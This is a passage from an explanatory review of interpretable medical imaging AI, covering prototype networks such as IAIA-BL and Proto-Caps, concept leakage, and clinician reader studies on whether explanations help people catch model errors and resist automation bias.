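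A companion study by the same three researchers, *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), supports this suspicion. It tested the same six models on 150 questions, using a written version of a matched pair: a sentence about the patient's race and sex was added without changing the clinical facts. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons, nearly as often as when the researchers deleted a finding that the model had named as a reason. Not every change reflects bias, because the added sentence sometimes contradicted the case, for instance by describing a 45-year-old before a question about a newborn.

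*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews ways of scoring medical reasoning. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo found that faithfulness was the least developed part. They identified only one clinical study that deleted the stated causes to see whether the answer changed, and that study used multiple-choice questions.

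## Does training on clinical criteria settle the question?

Developers can ask experts to label clinical signs, then train the network on those labels. This makes the network more likely to use the signs, but any resemblance between its prototypes and clinical criteria becomes weaker evidence of what it discovered, because the developers built the resemblance in.

### Teaching a network to read margins

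Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet to recognise the margins of breast masses on mammograms. The model seemed accurate, but it was using healthy tissue to decide whether a mass was spiculated. They then designed IAIA-BL, a version of ProtoPNet that learns from a radiologist's labels and markings.

The labels name the type of margin instead of the diagnosis: spiculated, indistinct (blurred) or circumscribed (sharply defined). The researchers had 1,136 images from 484 patients but left out 620 with obscured margins or a rare margin type.

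Radiologists drew a box around every mass, and on about 30 images one of them also traced the relevant part of the margin. Training penalizes prototypes of the correct margin type for matching anything outside the marked area, and prototypes of the other types for matching anything in the image. On a spiculated mass, for example, a spiculated prototype may match the spicules but not healthy tissue, and a circumscribed prototype should match nothing.

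A separate step then predicts malignancy from the three margin scores alone. The developers train it on biopsy results after the rest of the network is finished, so the biopsy results can't influence the prototypes.

The table compares IAIA-BL with ProtoPNet and VGG-16, an ordinary network with a heatmap added afterwards. The middle rows show what share of the heatmap's strongest 5% falls in the marked area.

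| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type (AUC) | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Heatmap inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45–53% |
| Heatmap on the traced margin | 41% | 24% | 21–24% |
| Malignancy (AUC) | 0.84 | not reported | 0.87 |

The radiologists, who had more information than the network, estimated malignancy with an AUC of 0.91. With only 75 test images for malignancy, the gap between IAIA-BL and VGG-16 could easily be due to chance. The gain in heatmap location is large, but the penalty trained the network to achieve it.

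The step from margin to malignancy is simple enough to compare with medical practice:

malignancy score = 6 × spiculated − 10 × indistinct − 16 × circumscribed

A higher score means a higher probability of cancer. The model rightly rates spiculated margins as the most suspicious and circumscribed ones as the least. But a higher indistinct score lowers the probability, even though Duke University's account of the project, *The First AI Breast Cancer Sleuth That Shows Its Work* (Pratt School of Engineering, 2022), lists fuzzy edges among the best predictors of breast cancer.

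The three margin scores depend on each other, so the weight of −10 can be misleading. At the start of training, each point of similarity to a prototype adds 1 to the score for its own margin type and subtracts 1 from each of the other two. With these starting weights, a point of similarity to an indistinct prototype would change the malignancy score by −10 + 16 − 6 = 0. The same calculation gives +32 for a spiculated prototype and −12 for a circumscribed one. Training adjusts the starting weights, so the real effects will differ. Still, the network may recognise blurred margins well without treating them as suspicious in the way radiologists do.

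### What followed IAIA-BL

*FPN-IAIA-BL* (Yang, Kishore and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, reports that IAIA-BL's prototypes often covered more than the margin, and sometimes the whole lesion. The paper's new network compares patches at several scales, so its prototypes can pick out smaller details. The average AUC for margin type fell from 0.95 to 0.88. The team's radiologists found the spiculated and circumscribed prototypes compelling, but the indistinct ones often responded to areas outside the lesion. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because healthy breast tissue also has soft boundaries.

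A more recent network for breast ultrasound, IBUS, receives radiologists' descriptions of the mass along with the image. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 14 datasets not used in training, covering 6,741 patients, and it reached an AUC of 0.824. Retraining it without the descriptions of the margin lowered the AUC to 0.781, a larger drop than removing any other kind of description caused. A version trained without any descriptions tended to focus on irrelevant structures even when its diagnosis was correct.

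Few studies in this field test on so many outside datasets. But a radiologist supplies the word "indistinct", so the drop in AUC shows that the description is useful, not that the network can recognise an indistinct margin by itself.

### Prototypes for named attributes

*Proto-Caps* (Gallée, 2025) applies a similar idea to lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be cancer. Its network learns eight attributes rated by radiologists, including margin, spiculation and roundness, and represents each with a separate list of numbers, called a capsule. For a new nodule, it finds the stored prototype closest to each capsule and reports the radiologists' rating for that prototype. It then predicts malignancy from the eight chosen prototypes. Unlike ProtoPNet, it therefore lets clinicians see which attribute each prototype is meant to show.

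The malignancy labels are also radiologists' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than biopsy results. Proto-Caps therefore learns to predict radiologists' opinions from features that radiologists chose, so its explanations are likely to resemble their reasoning. In a questionnaire, radiologists did say that the explanations matched their diagnostic criteria.

The network's malignancy prediction was correct for 93.1% of nodules, but a prediction counted as correct if it was within one point of the radiologists' rating. By this standard, a network that always answered 3 would be correct for every nodule rated 2, 3 or 4.

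Gallée also trained the network with fewer attribute labels. Accuracy for malignancy was 92.3% with 1% of the labels and 92.4% with none. The attributes made the explanation more specific without lowering accuracy, but this also means we can't tell from accuracy whether the network relies on them.

In one of two further, more direct tests, Gallée used whether a nodule's attribute ratings were correct to predict whether its malignancy rating was correct. These predictions were right 94.1% of the time. Always guessing "correct" would have been right 93.1% of the time, because that is how often the malignancy rating was correct, so the result is little evidence of a close link.

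The other test compared the weights given to each capsule's numbers when predicting its attribute and when predicting malignancy. If the spiculation capsule affected the malignancy rating only through spiculation, its two sets of weights should be closely related. The average correlation across capsules was 0.62, so one set accounts for about 38% of the variation in the other (0.62² ≈ 0.38). Gallée concludes that the attributes largely drive the decision. With a correlation of this size, the capsules could also be passing on other information.

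### Findings first, diagnosis second

Concept bottleneck models take this approach further. They predict a set of named findings, called concepts, and then predict the diagnosis from the concept scores. Le and colleagues distinguish them from prototype networks, but note that a model can be both if it learns a prototype for each concept. A clinician can correct a wrong concept score and see how the diagnosis changes.

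This works as intended only if each score represents its concept and nothing else. Suppose a network gives spiculated masses a score of 0.95 on images from a cancer centre's scanner and 0.75 on images from any other. It correctly reports "spiculated" in both cases, so a clinician would see nothing wrong. But the diagnosis step can use the difference in scores to tell whether an image came from the cancer centre's scanner. This is called leakage, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes it as the most fundamental drawback of training on concept labels.

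Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, explain why it happens. When developers train both steps together, the network can improve its diagnoses by storing extra information in the concept scores. This helps more if the list of concepts is incomplete. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment using features of a tumour biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may store this information in the score for grade. A doctor who corrected the grade could then unintentionally change what the model uses as evidence of spread.

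Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They take the information that the model's score gives about the diagnosis, subtract the information that the true concept gives, and divide the difference by the total uncertainty about the diagnosis. They count a negative result as zero.

Suppose half of all masses are malignant, and 80% of malignant masses are spiculated compared with 20% of benign ones. Knowing whether a mass is spiculated then removes about 28% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis. If the network's spiculation score alone correctly classified 95% of malignant masses and 95% of benign ones, it would remove about 71%. The leakage score would be 0.71 − 0.28 = 0.43.

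Some of that extra information could be medically sound. A heavily spiculated mass may be more suspicious than a slightly spiculated one, a difference that a score can express but a yes-or-no label can't. A high leakage score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself prove that the network uses a shortcut.

Developers can prevent leakage by training the two steps separately and passing on only a yes or no for each concept. But this discards the severity of a sign, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting a model to its listed concepts can make its predictions much worse. IAIA-BL compromises by training the steps separately but passing on the full margin scores. Its training does not reward storing information about malignancy in those scores, but the last step can still use anything they happen to contain.

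Another way to detect leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or the diagnosis. If the retrained model still diagnoses well, it must be passing information through the concept scores in some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and a related one, and found no sign of leakage in its own design but strong leakage in one that learns without expert concept labels.

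### Correcting and corrupting the concepts

In *CoPA*, Dong, Lin and Yang (2025) trained a model on images of skin lesions labelled with the seven signs of a clinical checklist for melanoma, such as an atypical pigment network, and examined what happens when someone changes the model's concepts. The model identified the signs with 77.1% accuracy and distinguished melanomas from benign moles with 86.0% accuracy. Always answering "benign" would be right for about 70% of the images in the collection.

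The researchers then changed one or two signs per image and recorded the effect on the diagnosis.

| Change to the predicted signs | Accuracy of the diagnosis | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | |
| One wrong sign corrected | 86.5% | +0.5 points |
| Two wrong signs corrected | 87.1% | +1.1 points |
| One correct sign made wrong | 83.6% | −2.4 points |
| Two correct signs made wrong | 82.8% | −3.2 points |

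Dong and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on its concepts. The changes are in the expected direction but small. The test set contained about 124 images, so a change of 3.2 points is about four images and a change of 0.5 points is less than one.

One explanation is that the remaining signs are usually enough for the right diagnosis. A dermatologist who misjudged one item on a seven-item checklist would often reach the same conclusion. Another explanation is that the concept scores carry extra information about the diagnosis, and changing one or two of them leaves most of it intact. Replacing all seven signs with random values would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still diagnosed well, it would have to be getting information from somewhere else.

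Even a large effect would show only that the diagnosis depends on the concept scores, not that the score for "atypical pigment network" comes from the pigment network in the image.

### Taught and discovered criteria

Nobody had told the ankle network about types of fracture, whereas Barnett and colleagues taught IAIA-BL which masses were spiculated and where to look.

In the earlier invented example, a prototype looked sensible with probability 0.9 if it responded to the sign and 0.6 if it responded to a shortcut. Suppose that marking the lesions raises these figures to 0.98 and 0.95, because almost every prototype now falls on a lesion. The likelihood ratio drops from 1.5 to about 1.03. Suppose also that a reader who knows how the developers trained the network already believes that 70% of the prototypes respond to the sign. After seeing a sensible prototype, the reader should raise this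 only to about 71%, so nearly all of the reader's confidence comes from knowing about the training rather than from seeing the prototype.

IAIA-BL's accuracy at naming margins in new images is better evidence. It agreed with one radiologist's labels with a kappa of 0.74, while earlier studies found kappas of 0.48 to 0.65 between radiologists. But the same radiologist labeled both the training and test images, so the network may have learned that person's habits as well as the general meaning of the terms. Labels from other radiologists would make a stronger test.

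A network may focus on the right region and output the right label but still use the wrong feature. The penalty wouldn't stop IAIA-BL from learning to label scanner texture inside the lesion "spiculated", so it needs the same tests on images with edited lesion margins as a network that wasn't trained on clinical criteria.

### The price of expert labels

Expert labels are expensive, though developers may not need many of the most detailed ones. Barnett and colleagues traced the margin on about 30 images, although a radiologist still had to label the margin type of every mass. Proto-Caps predicted most attributes about as accurately with 1% of the attribute labels as with all of them.

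Marking the relevant areas in microscope images of tissue is often impractical. Choukali, Chehel Amirani and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification*, point out that these images can be very large and contain many relevant areas, all of which a pathologist would have to mark. They propose a method that needs no markings. It first divides the benign and malignant images into groups of images that a separate neural network represents similarly. ProtoPNet then learns to predict these groups, called pseudo-classes, and the software converts each prediction back to benign or malignant.

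The method is meant to make the task too hard for simple shortcuts. Choukali and colleagues noticed that when ProtoPNet had to distinguish only two bird species, its prototypes showed irrelevant parts of the photographs, but with 50 species they showed the birds. Differences in background may be enough to separate two classes but are less likely to separate 50.

With two groups per diagnosis, average accuracy rose from 80.9% to 88.3%. Three pathologists rated the prototypes' medical relevance without knowing which method had produced each one. The average rating rose from 59.3% to 73.5% of the maximum, and reached 77.6% with eight groups per diagnosis.

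These ratings measure plausibility, and the groups could reflect something unhelpful, such as differences in how laboratories stain tissue. But because nobody taught the network any clinical signs, a match with one would be stronger evidence of discovery than it is in IAIA-BL.

### Signs that medicine has not described

Clinical criteria can also keep a network from using valid information. IAIA-BL predicts malignancy from the margin alone, although radiologists also consider features such as the shape of the mass. VGG-16 could use the whole image, and its slightly higher AUC might come from such features or from confounders. Barnett and colleagues mention that a network could estimate a patient's age from her breast density.

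The area that experts mark can also be too small. In an early experiment on public mammograms, a network that distinguished spiculated margins from other margins had an AUC of 0.64 on images cropped tightly to the mass. Including 100 more pixels on each side raised the AUC to 0.80. Barnett and colleagues suspect that the tight crops left out information needed to judge the margin.

Penalizing a network for using tissue outside the lesion would also make it less likely to learn an unknown sign there. Fides Schwartz, a radiology researcher who worked on IAIA-BL, thinks this is usually a reasonable trade-off. She told the Pratt School of Engineering that computers may see something people can't "in some rare instances", but probably not in most cases.

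Developers could look for those rare cases by training a second network on the same images without clinical criteria. If the second network found cancers that the first missed, they could test whether it had used a shortcut or a real sign that radiologists don't yet look for.

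## Do prototype explanations help clinicians judge the model?

Whether an explanation is valid and whether it helps clinicians are separate questions. Clinicians may not need the information in a valid explanation, and they may be persuaded by an explanation that is wrong.

Testing whether explanations help requires a reader study, in which clinicians judge cases with and without the model. The study also needs a condition in which clinicians see only the model's answer, because an accurate answer can improve their decisions even without an explanation.

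### Estimating the age of a fetus

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of their heads. They judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. In stage 1 they saw only the image. Stage 2 added the model's estimate, and stage 3 added prototype explanations.

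The model was a version of ProtoPNet that chose among 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide. Its explanations showed regions of the new scan beside similar regions of training images. On average, the four prototypes shown accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning.

| Measure | Image only | With estimate | With estimate and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
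| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Own estimate within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | not asked | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The model's estimates clearly helped clinicians. Adding prototypes brought a further improvement, but it was not statistically significant, so chance could easily account for it. Clinicians' confidence rose significantly when they saw the estimates and again when prototypes were added, but the prototypes had no significant effect on trust or on how closely clinicians followed the model.

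The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average. The clinicians' average error was much larger, so they would have done better by copying the model. If the prototypes had shown them which estimates to reject, they could have been more accurate than the model.

The change in error also varied widely between clinicians. With prototypes, six became more accurate and four became less accurate, and the changes ranged from 7.1 days less error to 4.6 days more. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the ten changes runs from about 4.5 days less error to 1.7 days more, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit or a small harm. Two clinicians' estimates always stayed within the model's range in both stages, which left little room for the prototypes to change them.

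Clinicians who said the explanations helped them tended to be the ones who improved. Nothing Nicolson and colleagues recorded beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. One clinician said that seeing which parts of the image the model used improved their trust and understanding. Another found that the boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image", and a third lost interest in the model's predictions.

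One clinician couldn't understand why some explanations involved fetuses of completely different ages. These explanations may have described the network accurately, because its developers had allowed each prototype to count towards several age ranges, but they were no use to that clinician.

By the end of the study, the clinicians were also less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice. Their average rating fell from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5, a significant drop. They gave these ratings only before and after the whole study, so the drop could be due to the prototypes, the model's estimates or the task itself.

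The task was unfamiliar to the sonographers, who normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, and have no training in judging age by eye. None of them had used heatmaps to analyse images before. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice or boredom could have affected the results with prototypes. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have become more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

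*Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound*, a 2022 poster by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, reports an earlier pilot that shows how misleading a very small study can be. A single clinician judged 64 images, and their error fell from 23.3 to 9.2 days with the model's estimates, then by another 0.8 days with prototypes. In the later study, the estimates reduced the average error by 7.8 days, little more than half as much. With only one clinician, the pilot also could not reveal that prototypes might help some clinicians and hinder others. The researchers had hoped to recruit 30 sonographers for the full study, and the ten clinicians who took part were still too few to settle whether prototypes help.

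### Relying on the model at the right times

Clinicians should follow a model when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. An estimate in days has no obvious point at which it becomes "wrong", so Nicolson and colleagues compare the model with the clinician.

They say a clinician relies on the model if the clinician's estimate moves closer to the model's after they see it. This is appropriate if the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's unaided one. Otherwise it is over-reliance. A clinician whose estimate doesn't move closer shows under-reliance if the model's was more accurate, and appropriate reliance if it wasn't.

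Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, the clinician's first estimate is 180 days, and the model's is 195. If the clinician then answers 190, this counts as appropriate reliance. The clinician has moved 10 of the 15 days towards the model, which gives a "weight of advice" of 10/15, or 0.67. In the study, the average weight was 0.65 with estimates alone and 0.71 with prototypes. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% of images, but neither change was significant.

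A clinician can score higher on this measure by following the model more often, without getting better at knowing when to follow it. If the model were better than the clinician on 80% of images, the clinician could score 80% by moving towards it every time, without looking at any explanations.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of AI advice. Explanations increased appropriate reliance overall. Participants accepted more of the correct advice when it came with explanations (74.6%, compared with 69.9% without), but they also rejected less of the wrong advice (37.7%, compared with 40.0% without).

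The gap between how often people accept correct and incorrect advice is a more direct measure of judgement. In this experiment, the gap was 9.9 percentage points without explanations (69.9 − 60.0) and 12.3 points with them (74.6 − 62.3). The increase was not significant, and the researchers caution against concluding that explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect.

### Did the prototype help, or the answer?

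Among studies with prototypes, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest improvement in accuracy. Its prototype network sorts the EEGs of intensive-care patients into six groups, including seizures and several patterns that resemble them. Eight people with medical backgrounds, none of them EEG experts, classified 100 recordings with and without the network's help. Their accuracy was 71% with help and 47% without.

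The two sessions were two weeks apart, and the researchers randomly chose who would get help in the first session. This makes practice a less likely explanation than in the fetal study. But the help was a bar chart of the network's predictions shown with a matching prototype. No group saw the bar chart alone, so the study can't separate the effect of the prototype from the effect of the predictions.

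Participants could have improved by choosing the tallest bar and ignoring the prototype. They also agreed with each other more with help (62% versus 47%), as we would expect if they were all following the same advice. Alternatively, the prototypes may have taught them what the patterns look like. All seven survey respondents thought they had become better at recognising the patterns after the session with help, while only three thought so after the session without it.

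Even a participant who studied the prototype would have had to guess why it matched. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't show how much features such as wave height contribute to the similarity.

Studies that separate the effect of the model's prediction from the effect of other kinds of explanation often find that the prediction accounts for most of the improvement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without the model, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. When the heatmap led surgeons to change their decision, the new decision was wrong 31% of the time.

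The form of the explanation may also matter. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study by Prinster and colleagues found that radiologists improved more with explanations that pointed to features of the current X-ray than with prototype-based ones. They also became more receptive to the model's advice, which helps only when the advice is good.

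### When the model is wrong

A clinician most needs an explanation when the model makes a mistake. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether prototypes help in such cases, using Proto-Caps, the network that predicts attributes such as spiculation before it predicts malignancy. Six radiologists were given a questionnaire with 36 lung nodules. They saw only the malignancy prediction for a third of the nodules, the prediction and attribute scores for another third, and the prediction, scores and prototypes for the rest.

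Proto-Caps is normally about 93% accurate, but the researchers chose nodules so that it was wrong on half. When it was right, the radiologists were most accurate with scores and prototypes. When it was wrong, they were least accurate with scores and prototypes, while scores alone made little difference. They also tended to become more confident in the wrong predictions as they saw more explanation.

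These results are tentative. Each kind of explanation came with different nodules, including only six that the network had misclassified, and those six may have been harder. The radiologists also saw a single flat image of each nodule, without the patient's history or the adjustable three-dimensional view they normally use, so they may have been easier to persuade.

If the pattern is real, a study could find that prototypes improve average accuracy even though they make the network's errors harder to catch. Suppose prototypes raised radiologists' accuracy by 5 percentage points when the network was right and lowered it by 10 when it was wrong. If the network were right 93% of the time, average accuracy would rise by about 4 points (0.93 × 5 − 0.07 × 10 ≈ 4).

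In a much larger experiment, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays and test results, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points when they saw a model's predictions with or without a heatmap.

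| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmap recovered 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Heatmaps may therefore help somewhat, but they are unlikely to undo the whole loss.

The explanations showed the models' faults. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted bones, whose density reflects age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. To avoid this mistake, they had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant and decide to discount the prediction.

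Prototypes might make such a fault clearer, for instance by showing the patient's spine next to another patient's spine. None of these studies gave clinicians prototypes from a deliberately biased network, so this is untested. The spine would also be an easy case, since scanner texture would not stand out in this way.

Clinicians also see fewer prototype matches than developers do. Nauta and colleagues recognised the emergency view in their hip X-rays because the same prototypes responded to it across many images. A clinician looking at the few matches for one patient may never notice the pattern. Prototypes can therefore help developers find a shortcut without helping a clinician who uses the finished model.

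### Warnings, abstention and harder comparisons

Another way to protect clinicians is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, as PIP-Net is meant to do when it abstains on unfamiliar images. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 259 clinicians, who were shown no explanations. When the model tended to be wrong about a condition, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions.

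Replacing the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered some of the lost accuracy. But clinicians then left more patients without treatment they needed than when they worked with no model. They may have taken the message as a sign that nothing was wrong with the patient. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. A real network could not do this, so abstention might work less well in a hospital.

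Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. Of the 33 studies that directly measured trust or confidence, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found mixed effects, and one found no effect.

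Both favourable studies tried to make clinicians think before accepting an answer. One showed evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. This is encouraging for prototypes, which are also past cases, but the studies involved only 10 and 16 clinicians.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations look more promising than heatmaps. However, they discuss the Proto-Caps questionnaire, which tested prototypes, among the unfavourable evidence on heatmap-type methods. Moving it to the example-based group would weaken the contrast. The most rigorous study in the example-based group used altered images instead of prototypes, and its 118 participants weren't medical experts.

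Evidence on explanations in general is just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that isn't limited to imaging, covers 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a study of ten clinicians, however, those with more experience followed the model more often.

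### What acceptance says about the model's knowledge

When clinicians accept an explanation, this may show little more than that they find it understandable, or at least compatible with what they expect. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists judging how far a cancer had spread placed the most trust in explanations that followed their usual clinical reasoning. A network that relies on a shortcut could gain the same trust if its prototypes looked familiar.

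Clinicians can want explanations without being good at using them. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom said it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Across all the kinds of explanation they tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

Clinicians' acceptance of a match would be strong evidence that the model has learned medical knowledge only if they usually rejected matches that depended on a shortcut. A similar condition applies to treating a prototype's sensible look as evidence.

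Clinicians who follow a model's accurate answers become more accurate even if the model uses a shortcut, so their better decisions don't prove that it has medical knowledge. A model may also have medical knowledge even if clinicians reject its explanations. The fetal network was far more accurate than the clinicians, including those who found its explanations baffling, and it may have used real signs of age that its prototypes showed poorly.

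Researchers can test what clinicians are responding to by giving them faulty explanations without telling them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test that kept the model's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the reasons for it. A similar study of prototypes could keep the network's diagnosis and replace the matching prototype with an unrelated one. If clinicians accepted the diagnosis just as often, their acceptance would not depend on the match.

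If clinicians accepted it less often, they would at least be paying attention to what the patches show. To learn whether clinicians can also recognise when a model relies on a sign, researchers would need prototypes already tested by editing images. They could then show clinicians a mix of matches that depend on the sign and matches that depend on a confounder, and see whether clinicians accept the sign-based matches more often.
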